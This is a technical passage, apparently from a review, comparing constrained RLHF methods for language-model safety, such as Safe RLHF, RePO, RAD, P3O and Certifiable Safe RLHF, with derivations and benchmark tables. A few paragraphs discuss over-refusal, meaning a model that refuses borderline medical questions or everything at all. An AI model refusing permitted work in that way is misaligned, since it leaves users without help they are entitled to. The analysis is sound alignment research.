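$$p\le\frac{17}{20+u}.$$

Unsafe responses can make up nearly 85% of all responses if their costs are just above 0, 68% if each has a cost of 5, and 42.5% even if each has the maximum cost of 20. For a limit on the average alone to guarantee that no more than 5% of responses are unsafe, it would have to be −19.

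Real models do much better than this worst case, but the offsetting is still substantial. Peng and colleagues scored several models on the PKU-SafeRLHF test prompts with a Safe RLHF cost model.

| Model and method | Average cost | Responses scored unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 9.4% |
| Alpaca-7B, SACPO | −8.32 | 19.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 23.3% |

The third model's average cost is almost 7 points below zero, yet nearly a quarter of its responses are unsafe according to the same cost model.

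Peng and colleagues also started training from a model that met the average limit even though nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Further training under the average constraint did not make it safer. This is expected of the Lagrangian method, because when the constraint has slack, the multiplier falls and training concentrates on helpfulness.

### One multiplier per prompt

A per-prompt constraint does not let slack on one prompt offset a violation on another. If any response distribution is allowed, the problem splits into a separate one for each prompt. The multiplier for prompt $x$, $\lambda(x)$, minimizes that prompt's dual function, and the best policy for the prompt is the Gibbs policy at that multiplier. The multiplier is 0 for prompts where the most helpful policy already meets the limit.

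The earlier example with two equally common prompts shows the difference. The harmful response has a reward of 2 for one prompt and 4 for the other, and the limit is 0.

| | Average constraint | Per-prompt constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Multipliers | 1.5 for both prompts | 1 and 2 |
| Harmful responses | 27% and 73% | 50% and 50% |
| Optimal objective | 1.62 | 1.50 |

A single multiplier applies the same penalty per unit of harm to every prompt, so the best policy concentrates harm on the prompt where it adds the most reward. In practice, the resulting model could be safe on most topics and consistently harmful on one. The per-prompt constraint lowers the objective by 0.12 points in this example, and it still lets safe responses offset harmful ones to the same prompt.

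A per-prompt limit also needs a stronger version of Slater's condition. A single prompt with no sufficiently safe response makes the whole problem infeasible, whereas under an average limit other prompts can make up for it. *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025), which plans motion for self-driving cars, uses the multiplier to detect these cases. The multiplier is zero in safe states, finite on the boundary of safety and infinite where no safe option exists. The software treats any value above a set threshold as infinite. A language-model developer could use the same test to find prompts that need a standard refusal or a different limit.

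Estimating a separate multiplier for each prompt takes more data per prompt than estimating a single multiplier, because each estimate can use only the responses to that prompt. If refusals are rare, the sample may contain none, and the estimate may then have no finite value. The search itself is easy for prompts in the training set. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* finds its single multiplier by binary search, and the same search works for each prompt separately.

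Updating a separate multiplier for each prompt during training would be harder still. In Safe RLHF, each prompt comes up three or four times per round, with two responses each time, so each multiplier would be updated from only six to eight noisy measurements.

A prompt that was not in training has no precomputed multiplier. A developer could solve for $\lambda(x)$ by sampling and scoring many responses to each new prompt, but this takes a lot of computation. An ordinary trained model does not receive $\lambda(x)$ as an input, so how cautiously it responds depends on what it learned from similar prompts in its training data.

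Control researchers have instead trained a second network to predict the multiplier from the state. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) updates this network on a different schedule from the policy, and starts training it only when the predicted cost gets close to the limit. Such a network can make oscillation worse. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* counters this partly by training the network with supervised regression towards a target value for each multiplier. Similarity between prompts can be more misleading than closeness between physical states, since changing one word can turn a harmless question into a dangerous one.

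### Training on the worst responses

Tail methods address offsetting more directly. *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) introduces RA-RLHF, which starts by training on the whole batch so that the model also learns from good responses, then gradually narrows training to the lowest-scoring share $\alpha$ of each batch. It uses one reward model and sets no limit on cost.

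The experiments used GPT-2, a small language model, to complete film reviews with positive sentiment. On the most negative prompts, the method's average sentiment score was −0.44, compared with −1.16 for ordinary RLHF. The text became slightly less fluent, as perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a sample of good text, rose from 44.3 to 47.4. Training on a smaller share of the batch, by lowering $\alpha$ from 0.4 to 0.2, raised average reward from 1.57 to 1.76 and perplexity from 46.3 to 48.6.

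RA-RLHF needs a separate model for each level of risk. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a single model that takes $\alpha$ as an input, so a developer can adjust how cautious it is after training. A second network predicts the threshold where the tail begins for each prompt and value of $\alpha$.

They compared the methods on a harmlessness task with the very small model Pythia-70M, scored by a Safe RLHF cost model.

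| Training | Average cost, worst 20% | Average cost, worst 80% |
|---|---|---|
| RA-RLHF for the worst 90% | −5.57 | −8.74 |
| RA-RLHF for the worst 10% | −8.48 | −9.14 |
| One adjustable model | −8.54 | −9.19 |

The two RA-RLHF models differ by 0.4 points over the worst 80% of responses, but by 2.9 points over the worst 20%. A limit on average cost would barely distinguish them. The task rewarded only harmlessness, so it does not measure how much making the worst responses safer would reduce helpfulness.

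Liu and colleagues compute the tail separately for each prompt and then average over prompts, so low costs on some prompts can offset high costs on others. In the example with costs of −10 and 5, each prompt has only one response, so each tail is that response's cost and the average is still −2.5. Pooling all prompts before taking the tail would put the unsafe response first in the tail.

Neither method enforces a tail limit. If one were added, the usual proof of a zero duality gap would not apply, because the set of allowed policies need not be convex. Mixing two policies that each meet a tail limit can produce one that exceeds it. Suppose the worst half of responses must have an average cost of at most 0. One policy always has a cost of 0, and another has a cost of 1 a quarter of the time and −1 otherwise. Both meet the limit exactly. If a coin toss chooses between them, an eighth of the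 responses cost 1 and half cost 0, so the worst half averages 0.25.

There is a way around this. The tail limit holds if, for some threshold $\eta$,

$$\eta+\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(c-\eta,0)\big]\le b.$$

For a fixed $\eta$, this is an ordinary limit on the average of a new cost, which counts only the amount of the original cost above $\eta$. The duality results apply again if some policy stays strictly below this limit. The developer can solve the problem for several values of $\eta$ and keep the best policy. A policy that meets the limit for any $\eta$ also meets the tail limit, so an imperfect choice of $\eta$ only makes the constraint stricter than necessary.

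### Comparing whole distributions of cost

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, compare the trained model's whole distribution of costs with the reference model's. Their method, RAD, is based on first-order stochastic dominance. This condition requires that, when each model's costs are sorted from lowest to highest, the trained model's cost is no higher than the reference model's at every quantile. If this condition holds, the trained model's average cost, tail average and chance of exceeding any given threshold are also no higher.

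Dominance is relative to the reference model, so it guarantees little if that model is often harmful. It also pools all prompts, so the trained model could become harmful on prompts where the reference model was safe if it improved enough on others.

The constraint that RAD trains on is looser than dominance. It requires

$$\int_0^1 w(q)\,\max\big(Q_{\text{ref}}(q)-Q_\pi(q),\,0\big)\,dq\ge\kappa,$$

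where $Q(q)$ is the cost at quantile $q$, $w(q)$ is a chosen weight, and $\kappa$ is the required improvement. The integral adds up the quantiles where the trained model is safer and ignores those where it is more harmful. Suppose the reference model always has a cost of 0, the weights are equal and $\kappa=10$. A model with a cost of −20 for 60% of responses and 20 for the other 40% scores 12, so it satisfies the constraint. Its average cost is only −4, and a limit of −10 on the average would rule it out. With equal weights, RAD's constraint is therefore weaker than the corresponding average constraint.

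Chittepu and colleagues state the missing condition, which is that the trained model is no worse than the reference at any quantile. When this holds, a $\kappa$ of 10 guarantees that the weighted risk falls by at least 10. They report that the ignored part usually approaches zero towards the end of training. A developer should measure the ignored part on the finished model before relying on the guarantee.

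Training gives each response its usual reward plus a bonus for every quantile of the current cost distribution that its own cost does not exceed. The bonuses come from an optimal-transport calculation, which finds the way to turn one distribution into another with the lowest transport cost, and a multiplier scales them. Like a tail limit, this constraint can allow two policies but not their mixture, so the standard duality theorem does not cover it.

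Chittepu and colleagues used Qwen2.5-3B with reward and cost models trained on BeaverTails. The reference model's average cost was about 0, so they set $\kappa=10$ for RAD and a limit of −10 for Safe RLHF. The cost model classified 55% of the reference model's responses and 93% of Safe RLHF's as safe. The table shows RAD's results with different weights. The HarmBench column gives RAD's wins and losses against Safe RLHF on adversarial prompts, as judged by GPT-4o-mini, excluding ties.

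| Weight on quantiles | Safe responses | HarmBench wins / losses | Helpfulness relative to Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 92% | 38.0% / 39.8% | Similar |
| Around the 90th percentile | 88% | 39.6% / 31.8% | Lower |
| Worst 10% only (CVaR) | 97% | 28.6% / 24.9% | Lower |
| Linear | 94% | 34.2% / 28.9% | Lower |
| Wang | 96% | 24.7% / 25.5% | Similar |
| Power | 96% | 30.4% / 20.7% | Similar |
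| Exponential | 96% | 28.0% / 19.9% | Similar |

The linear, Wang, power and exponential formulas all give more weight to higher costs. The power and exponential versions had the best combination of results, with more safe responses than Safe RLHF, a clear lead on HarmBench and similar helpfulness. RAD and Safe RLHF also use different reinforcement learning algorithms, but RAD with equal weights did about as well as Safe RLHF, which suggests that the improvement came from the extra weight on high costs. The evidence comes from three training runs per version, and some results varied widely between runs.

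The CVaR version had the largest share of safe responses even though its average cost was higher than Safe RLHF's. Ranking the two models by average cost would therefore have favoured the one with more unsafe responses.

HC-RLHF, an earlier method from the same group, instead guards against misjudging a model's average cost because of an unlucky sample. It tests the trained model on held-out data and accepts it only if an upper confidence bound on its average cost is below the limit. However, 95% confidence that the average is below the limit does not mean that 95% of responses are safe.

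### The case for the average

The average is much easier to estimate than the tail. In a batch of 256 responses, every response contributes to the average, but only two or three belong to the worst 1%. Chittepu and colleagues had to combine samples from all their GPUs to have enough to estimate the quantiles. A limit on the average also needs only one multiplier, and the duality results apply to it.

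Stricter constraints can also make a model refuse too much. Dai and colleagues warn against over-optimizing for harmlessness, because a model that refuses everything is safe but useless. Liu and colleagues recommend less risk aversion for casual conversation and creative writing, where too much caution can make responses less helpful or less varied.

Under a per-prompt constraint, a safety margin can force more refusals. Suppose a useful answer to a question about medication has a cost of −1 and a refusal has a cost of −8, so the cost model classifies both as safe. With a per-prompt limit of −3, the model would have to refuse at least 29% of the time. With an average limit of −3, it could always answer, as long as responses to other prompts had low enough costs. This offsetting lets the developer require a margin overall without forcing refusals on every borderline question.

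A developer can set the average limit $b$ by experiment, lowering it until the share of unsafe responses on held-out prompts is acceptable. That share may change after release if the mix of prompts changes.

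## Rectified costs and fixed penalties

A limit on average cost lets safe responses offset unsafe ones. RePO, which Peng and colleagues presented at NeurIPS 2025, prevents this by replacing the cost $c$ with the rectified cost $c^+=\max(c,0)$. A response with cost −10 then counts as 0 and cannot make up for one with cost 5. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* also takes a maximum with zero, but applies it to the average cost of all responses and keeps the weight on the penalty fixed.

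### How RePO trains a model

RePO's objective is

$$\mathbb{E}[r]-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[c^+].$$

Each training step has four parts:

1. Sample a response to each prompt in a batch and score it with the reward and cost models.
2. Split the batch into safe responses, with $c\le0$, and unsafe ones.
3. Update the model. Safe responses contribute only their reward. Unsafe responses contribute their reward with weight $1/(1+\lambda)$ and their cost with weight $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$.
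4. Raise $\lambda$ by a step size times the batch's average rectified cost, up to a cap.

The average rectified cost is never negative, so $\lambda$ never falls, unlike the multiplier in Safe RLHF. Peng and colleagues capped $\lambda$ at 15 for Alpaca-7B and 80 for Llama-3.2-3B. With the Alpaca step size of 0.1, an average rectified cost of 5 would raise $\lambda$ from 1 to its cap of 15 in 28 steps.

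The update in part 3 only approximates the objective. PPO compares each response's cost with a prediction from a second network, and in RePO this network predicts the ordinary cost instead of the rectified one. If it predicts a cost of 6 for some prompt, which is about Alpaca-7B's average before training, an unsafe response with cost 3 is better than expected, so the cost term makes it more likely. Later in training, the error can make the penalty too large instead. If the prediction has dropped to −12, a response with cost 1 is 13 points worse than expected and one with cost 5 is 17 points worse, so the slightly unsafe response gets almost as large a penalty as the much worse one.

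Dividing by $1+\lambda$ also limits the strength of the penalty. On Alpaca-7B, Peng and colleagues multiplied the reward term by 0.1 and the cost term by 1, so the weight on an unsafe response's cost is $10\lambda/(1+\lambda)$ times the weight on a safe response's reward. This ratio is 5 at $\lambda=1$ and 9.4 at the cap of $\lambda=15$, and it cannot exceed 10 for any $\lambda$. On Llama, where the reward scale was 0.05, the ratio rises from 10 to 19.8, with an upper limit of 20.

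### What the equivalence theorem proves

Theorem 1 of the RePO paper states that the per-response constraint is equivalent to a min-max problem with the rectified cost. If the average of a quantity that is never negative equals zero, then every response with positive probability must contribute zero. So $\mathbb{E}[c^+]=0$ means that the model never produces a response with a positive cost. The min-max problem is

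$$\min_\pi\max_{\lambda\ge0}\Big[-\mathbb{E}[r]+\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[c^+]\Big].$$

As in Safe RLHF's min-max problem, the inner maximization rules out policies that violate the constraint by making their objective infinite. For the rest, the last term is zero and the original objective remains. The proof is correct, and it does not need Slater's condition because it never swaps the minimum and the maximum. But it only shows that two ways of writing the problem agree. Peng and colleagues do not prove that RePO converges, or that the model it produces is feasible. (Ma and colleagues do prove convergence for a related method, Ma et al. (2025), *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning Without Strong Duality*, which they tested in a grid world.)

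For a language model with ordinary sampling, neither version of the problem has a solution if one possible response is unsafe. Softmax gives that response some probability, so $\mathbb{E}[c^+]$ is positive for all weights, and the inner maximum is always infinite. The per-response constraint is therefore impossible to satisfy under these conditions, though *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* describes it as hard to solve with neural networks. A developer could avoid this by sampling only from the most likely tokens, provided that no unsafe response consists entirely of such tokens.

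If the network could represent any distribution, including ones that exclude unsafe responses, the constraint would be feasible. Slater's condition would still fail, because the rectified cost leaves no slack. Peng and colleagues conclude that strong duality is very likely to fail as well, and give this as one of their main reasons for using a penalty that never decreases. However, the duality gap is zero when the set of responses is finite and the reference model has some chance of answering each prompt safely, although no finite multiplier achieves the dual value.

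The earlier example with one prompt and two responses had the same problem when its limit was −1. With rectified costs, the harmful response A has reward 2 and cost 1, while B has reward 0 and cost 0. At $\beta=1$ and any finite $\lambda$, the best policy gives A with probability $\sigma(2-\lambda)$, which is always positive, so the update always raises $\lambda$. The penalty grows without limit, but more and more slowly, and the model becomes steadily safer. If $\lambda$ starts at 1, the step size is 0.1 and the policy is trained to its optimum at every step, $\lambda$ is about 6.6 after 1,000 steps and the model gives A 1% of the time. After 100,000 steps, $\lambda$ is about 11.2 and the model gives A 0.01% of the time.

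Sampling can hide the remaining violations. If a batch of 128 responses contains no unsafe ones, $\lambda$ does not change, but a model that gives unsafe responses 2% of the time would produce such a batch about one time in 13. A pause in $\lambda$ is therefore weak evidence that the model satisfies the strict constraint.

Capping $\lambda$ at $\lambda_{\max}$ turns the min-max problem into training with a fixed penalty of $\lambda_{\max}\mathbb{E}[c^+]$, because $\mathbb{E}[c^+]$ is never negative and so the worst $\lambda$ between 0 and $\lambda_{\max}$ is always $\lambda_{\max}$. Raising $\lambda$ gradually can affect the path that training takes, but not which policy is optimal.

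### Results on Alpaca and Llama

Peng and colleagues compared RePO with Safe RLHF and SACPO. The table shows the change in average reward from the starting model, along with the share of responses that the cost model and GPT-4 classified as safe.

| Starting model | Method | Change in reward | Safe, cost model | Safe, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | n/a | 43.99% | 23.74% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −0.71 | 90.58% | 51.16% |
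| Alpaca-7B | SACPO | −0.19 | 80.72% | 59.50% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | +1.01 | 96.08% | 72.03% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None | n/a | 41.59% | 21.98% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −1.20 | 76.74% | 45.91% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | SACPO | +2.90 | 53.73% | 24.95% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | RePO | +0.16 | 91.46% | 68.60% |

RePO produced the largest share of safe responses in every case. It also made both models slightly more helpful according to the reward model, though SACPO improved Llama's reward more. But after RePO training, about 4% of Alpaca's responses and 9% of Llama's still had positive costs, so neither model satisfied the strict constraint.

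Rectification can reduce the number of unsafe responses even when average costs are similar. The Alpaca models had average costs of −13.85 with RePO and −12.50 with Safe RLHF, but RePO had less than half as many unsafe responses. In a separate experiment, Peng and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B five times with each method on each of three sets of prompts. By the end of training, only a few of the 128 responses in a RePO batch were unsafe, compared with about a third for Safe RLHF.

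The two columns of safe shares use different prompts, so the difference between them does not measure how much the judges disagree. The cost model scored responses to the PKU-SafeRLHF test prompts. GPT-4 (specifically GPT-4o) scored responses to 100 of those prompts and 418 others, which covered dangerous physical advice, hate speech, controversial topics and malicious instructions. On the 100 shared prompts, GPT-4 rated 94% of RePO's Alpaca responses as safe, 81% of Safe RLHF's and 69% of SACPO's. On the prompts about dangerous physical advice, the shares were 49%, 22% and 33%.

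RePO and Safe RLHF differed in more than the rectified cost, although Peng and colleagues regard the comparison as a test of that cost alone. For Alpaca, they used Dai and colleagues' released Safe RLHF model instead of training one under matching conditions. For Llama, they trained both models, but RePO's learning rate was 2.5 times as high, and they list separate scales for reward and cost only for RePO. RePO's advantage was also less consistent in direct comparisons. With GPT-4 as the judge on the 100 shared prompts, RePO won 63% of the Alpaca comparisons and Safe RLHF won 18%, but the two Llama models won 42% each.

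### When a finite penalty is exact

If the penalty applies to the average violation, a finite weight can be enough. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, propose a method called P3O that maximizes

$$J_r(\pi)-\kappa\max\big(J_c(\pi)-b,\,0\big)$$

with a fixed weight $\kappa$. They prove that this problem has the same solutions as the constrained one if $\kappa$ is at least as large as the optimal multiplier $\lambda^\star$. Such a penalty is called exact.

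The tangent argument from the proof of zero duality gap explains why. A policy that exceeds the limit by $v$ can achieve a reward of at most $P^\star+\lambda^\star v$. The penalty subtracts $\kappa v$, so if $\kappa>\lambda^\star$, the penalty always outweighs any reward gained by exceeding the limit. When $\kappa=\lambda^\star$, a policy that exceeds the limit can tie with the constrained optimum. For example, the two-state agent that starts on the left three times in four has $\lambda^\star=1$. With a weight of 1, always crossing has a penalized value of $1-1/2=1/2$, the same as the constrained optimum, even though it breaks the limit. The theorem therefore requires a weight strictly above the multiplier, unless something else, such as a KL penalty, rules out ties.

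The next table compares three ways of using the same weight in the earlier two-response example. Each entry is the probability that the best policy gives the harmful response A.

| Weight | Ordinary Lagrangian | Penalty on average violation | Penalty on each unsafe response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73% | 73% | 82% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 73% |
| 2 | 12% | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 50% | 5% |
| 10 | Almost 0 | 50% | 0.03% |

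With the ordinary Lagrangian, a developer has to find the right weight, because a larger one makes the model safer than the limit requires. With a penalty on the average violation, any weight of 1 or more works, but the policy still gives the harmful answer half the time because the average limit allows it. With RePO's penalty on each unsafe response, harmful answers become rarer as the weight grows but never disappear.

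The KL penalty gives RLHF a unique best policy for each multiplier, but it also prevents any finite weight from enforcing the strict constraint. To enforce a constraint exactly, the weight must exceed the largest gain in the objective per unit of violation. Starting from a policy that always answers B, giving A a small probability $p$ raises the objective by about $p(3-\log p)$ and the rectified cost by $p$. The gain per unit is therefore 9.9 when $p=0.001$ and 16.8 when $p$ is one in a million, and it grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero. Without the KL penalty, the gain would always be 2, and any weight above 2 would make the model always answer B.

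The proof for P3O assumes that the constrained optimum also maximizes the Lagrangian at $\lambda^\star$, which can fail when there is a duality gap. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks (2022)* likewise assumes that an optimal policy and multiplier exist, for a version with a separate multiplier in each state. In the earlier example, where the model had to always answer A or always answer B, A raised the objective by 2 and exceeded the limit by 1, and the dual's best multiplier was 1. With a penalty weight of 1.5, A still maximizes the penalized objective. With a weight above 2, B does, and B is the constrained optimum. Fixed penalties can therefore work despite a duality gap, but the optimal multiplier is no longer a guide to how large the weight should be.

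*CSPO* (2026) notes that smooth penalties, such as the square of the violation, barely penalize small violations, so they usually become exact only as the weight goes to infinity. In the two-response example, a squared penalty leaves the average cost about 0.05 above the limit with a weight of 10 and about 0.005 above it with a weight of 100. Large weights also amplify the noise in training updates.

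P3O performed well on simulated robots. In one task, an ant-like robot earned reward by moving in a wide circle but had to keep the cost it incurred for leaving a safe region below 50. Over five runs, P3O with its fixed penalty averaged a reward of 254 at a cost of 46, while PPO with an adjustable multiplier averaged 190 at a cost of 28. P3O's results were also stable over a wide range of penalty weights, as expected from the theory, although a second theorem shows that the worst-case error from using old samples grows in proportion to the weight.

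### Penalizing the unsafe label

A rectified cost penalizes a response only slightly when its cost is just above zero. With a weight of 10, a response with cost 0.01 has a penalty of only 0.1. *BSO* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with a fixed penalty, subtracting a constant $C$ from the reward of any response labelled unsafe. The optimal policy is the Gibbs policy for this reduced reward. It still gives unsafe responses some probability for any finite $C$, and matches the strict constraint only as $C$ goes to infinity.

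BSO trains directly on preference pairs, where a very large $C$ makes the updates unstable. Nguyen and colleagues therefore change the data and then train with a moderate $C$. If the more helpful response in a pair is unsafe and the other is safe, they swap the winner and loser. If both are unsafe, they drop the pair. With the logistic version of their loss, this procedure recovers SafeDPO.

The BSO theorem shows that the method recovers the optimal policy for a given $C$, but it assumes that the preferences reflect helpfulness. After the swap, safe responses are always preferred to unsafe ones. For such pairs, the logistic loss keeps falling as the model makes the unsafe response less likely, so it has no minimum at any finite log-odds. The swap removes the large constant from the formula, but satisfying the strict constraint would still require infinite log-odds.

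*Cognitive Policy-Driven LLM for Diagnosis and Intervention of Cognitive Distortions* (2026) penalizes unsafe strategies in emotional-support conversations and shows that the policy becomes fully safe as the penalty goes to infinity. It presents this result as motivation for the method rather than a guarantee, because the penalties it uses are finite.

*Every Sample Counts* (2026) sets constraints on individual training examples and increases the probability of a desired refusal for unsafe prompts. A network can satisfy this kind of constraint more easily than one requiring every unsafe string to have zero probability, which it cannot achieve. For example, a model that refuses a prompt 99.9% of the time exceeds a floor of 99%. The method relaxes its constraints with slack variables, which measure how far each example falls short, and penalizes the total. If the penalty is proportional to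 the shortfall, this is equivalent to a separate fixed penalty on each example.

### What Certifiable Safe RLHF certifies

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* uses a P3O-style penalty on the average violation. Its cost model is a classifier that outputs the probability that a response is unsafe, so costs lie between 0 and 1. Theorem 4.1 states that if rewards are at most $R_{\max}$ in absolute value and the fixed penalty weight is at least $R_{\max}/\varepsilon$, the optimal policy for the penalized objective exceeds the cost limit by at most $\varepsilon$. This policy also earns at least as much reward as the best feasible policy.

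The theorem does not need Slater's condition or a zero duality gap. Compared with a policy that meets the limit, one that exceeds it by more than $\varepsilon$ loses more to the penalty than it could gain in reward. This argument works even for a network with a duality gap, provided that the network can meet the limit and training finds the best possible weights. PPO does not guarantee that training will find them.

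The proof also assumes that the best feasible policy has a nonnegative reward, although the theorem allows negative rewards. If rewards range from $-R_{\max}$ to $R_{\max}$, the possible gain is twice as large, so the weight must be at least $2R_{\max}/\varepsilon$. The theorem also omits the KL penalty used in training.

With the paper's settings, the certificate guarantees nothing. The experiments used a weight of 20 and clipped scores at 50. If rewards can reach 50, the theorem allows the average cost to exceed the limit by $50/20=2.5$, but costs cannot be higher than 1. Reducing $\varepsilon$ to 0.05 would require a weight of 1,000, or 2,000 with the correction for negative rewards. The paper acknowledges using a moderate weight, chosen by experiment, instead of one that satisfies the theorem.

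The limit on cost is unclear. The paper requires the average cost minus $d$ to be at most 0, but lists $d$ as −0.4 and −0.5. No policy could meet these limits as written, so the penalty would apply in every batch. The values make more sense under the opposite sign convention, used in Safe RLHF, which makes the limits 0.4 and 0.5. But a model could then meet the 0.4 limit even if 40% of its responses were certain to be harmful. The theorem covers only average cost, as the paper points out, so a useful certificate would need a much lower limit. An average of at most 0.05, for example, would ensure that no more than 10% of responses had a predicted probability of harm above one half.

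The researchers tried several values for the weight. When the weight varied between 3 and 10, many responses to jailbreak prompts, which try to get around a model's safety training, remained unsafe. With a fixed weight of 30, all responses scored as safe, but many became less helpful. They chose 20 as a compromise. In exact-penalty theory, helpfulness stops falling once the weight is large enough, so a developer should not have to make this trade-off.

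Noise in the batches could explain the difference. The algorithm applies the full penalty when a batch's average cost is over the limit and no penalty otherwise. If the optimal multiplier is 1 and the fixed weight is 20, training roughly balances when 5% of batches are over the limit. With a standard error of 0.05 per batch, the true average cost is then about 0.08 below the limit. A weight of 100 would put it about 0.12 below. A larger weight therefore makes the model more cautious, even when the exact optimum does not change. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026) identifies a related bias, which arises because these methods estimate both the violation and its gradient from samples. Helpfulness would also fall as the weight grows if the penalty applied in every batch, as the literal reading of $d$ implies.

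Certifiable Safe RLHF changes both the cost model and the objective, and tests each change separately. The table shows the share of responses that human evaluators judged safe on the paper's own prompts and on JailbreakBench, a set of 200 jailbreak prompts.

| Cost model | Objective | Own prompts | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Adjustable multiplier | 64.0% | 57.0% |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed penalty | 70.3% | 67.5% |
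| New classifier | Adjustable multiplier | 75.3% | 71.0% |
| New classifier | Fixed penalty | 93.6% | 91.5% |

The fixed penalty helped with both cost models, but much more with the new classifier. WildGuard, a separate safety classifier, gave similar results on JailbreakBench. These results are good evidence that the complete method works better than Safe RLHF on these prompts, but they do not show that the form of the penalty is responsible. Safe RLHF's costs can differ by tens of points and the classifier's by at most 1, so the same weight affects the model very differently in each case. Human evaluators found the new method only slightly less harmful than SACPO, with a win rate of 51.9%.

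The paper also gives a guarantee for individual responses chosen by best-of-$N$ with $r-\lambda\max(c-b,0)$ as the score. If at least one candidate meets the limit and the weight $\lambda$ is at least $R_{\max}/\varepsilon$ (again assuming nonnegative rewards), the chosen response exceeds the limit by at most $\varepsilon$. This holds even if training does not find the optimal policy. With 10 candidates for each of 80 prompts, a human expert judged 76 of the chosen responses safe, compared with 49 for Safe RLHF. A simpler rule, which discards every candidate over the limit and returns the most helpful one left, would give a stronger guarantee without any weight. Both rules rely on the cost model's scores, which can differ from human judgements of harm.

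## What the learned cost model measures

Every guarantee so far limits the score that a trained network gives to responses. Even the strictest constraint, under which no response may score above zero, allows any harm that the network scores as safe. A guarantee about harm must also link the network's score to people's judgement of the response.

### Comparisons, labels and the zero point

Safe RLHF trains its cost model on labelled pairs of responses. In each pair, let $y_w$ be the response that annotators ranked as more harmful and $y_l$ the other one. The label $s$ is +1 for an unsafe response and −1 for a safe one. The loss that Dai and colleagues minimize is

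$$\mathcal L_C=-\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(c(x,y_w)-c(x,y_l)\big)+\log\sigma\big(s_w\,c(x,y_w)\big)+\log\sigma\big(s_l\,c(x,y_l)\big)\Big].$$

The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry comparison. The other two push the scores of unsafe responses above zero and those of safe responses below it. If an unsafe response scores 2 and a safe one scores −1, the comparison term contributes 0.05 to the loss and the label terms contribute 0.44. Adding 2 to both scores leaves the comparison term at 0.05, because the difference is still 3, but raises the label terms to 1.33. With comparisons alone, both sets of scores would fit the data equally well, so a limit of 0 would have no particular meaning.

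Dai and colleagues interpret each safety label as an additional comparison, made against an imagined response $y_0$ that lies on the boundary between safe and unsafe and has a score of 0. Labelling a response unsafe means ranking it as more harmful than $y_0$, which has probability $\sigma(c(x,y)-0)=\sigma(c(x,y))$. An annotator is therefore equally likely to choose either label when a response scores 0. Annotators never see $y_0$, so the interpretation relies on them drawing the boundary in roughly the same place for every prompt.

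A developer without labels could set a limit relative to the reference model, as PeCAN does, but Latham and Moharrami point out that this differs from an absolute limit.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* argues that the comparisons can outweigh the labels in the loss. With $K$ responses to a prompt, there are $K(K-1)/2$ pairs but only $K$ labels, so a safe response that annotators rank below even safer ones could get a positive score. In the paper's example, five responses are enough to raise a safe response's score to 0.1 when the safer alternative scores −0.9. But this calculation counts each label only once, whereas the loss above counts both responses' labels in every pair. With the labels counted that way, the same response scores −0.45. If the rankings agree with the labels and the network can score each response freely, minimising the published loss never gives a safe response a positive score.

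Dai and colleagues also tried using only a safety classifier's output as the cost, but this improved harmlessness much less than the combined loss did. The classifier in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* did better, but it learned from different data, including jailbreak responses.

### What an average of scores means

Under the logistic model, a score is the logarithm of the odds that an annotator will label the response unsafe. Lowering a response's score from 3 to −3 reduces the chance of an unsafe label from 95% to 5%. Lowering another response's score from −6 to −12 reduces that chance only from 0.25% to 0.0006%, yet it lowers the average cost by the same amount.

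The scores also measure agreement more directly than severity. If four in five annotators would call a response unsafe, its ideal score is $\log 4\approx1.4$, and if 99 in 100 would, it is 4.6. A minor offence that everyone recognizes can therefore have a higher cost than serious harm that some annotators miss. The comparisons carry some information about severity, but it too affects the score through how often people agree on the ranking. More careful annotators would stretch the whole scale, so a limit of −3 need not mean the same thing for two cost models.

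Averaging $\sigma(c)$ instead of $c$ would give the predicted share of responses that annotators would label unsafe. This share is easier to interpret and is still linear in the response distribution, so the duality results would apply. However, the predicted probabilities would have to be well calibrated, which high classification accuracy does not ensure. In a well-calibrated model, about 5% of the responses with a predicted probability of 5% are actually unsafe.

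### How accurate the scores are

Dai and colleagues tested each round's cost model on held-out data. They trained the combined model in the last column on a balanced sample from all three rounds and used it only for evaluation.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct ranking of pairs | 74.47% | 76.07% | 74.17% | 70.44% |
| Correct safety label | 95.62% | 84.54% | 85.88% | 85.83% |

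The ranking accuracy may be close to the best possible, because annotators agreed on safety only 66.53% of the time. If each annotator independently gives the more common answer with the same probability $q$, two annotators agree with probability $q^2+(1-q)^2$, so $q$ is about 79%. Even a perfect model of the majority view would then match a single annotator only 79% of the time. The safety labels must be more consistent than this, because the cost models predicted them more accurately.

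A single accuracy figure combines two kinds of error with different consequences. Scoring safe responses as unsafe makes the trained model too cautious, while scoring unsafe responses as safe allows it to produce harmful ones. If only 10% of test responses were unsafe, a cost model that scored every response as safe would still be 90% accurate.

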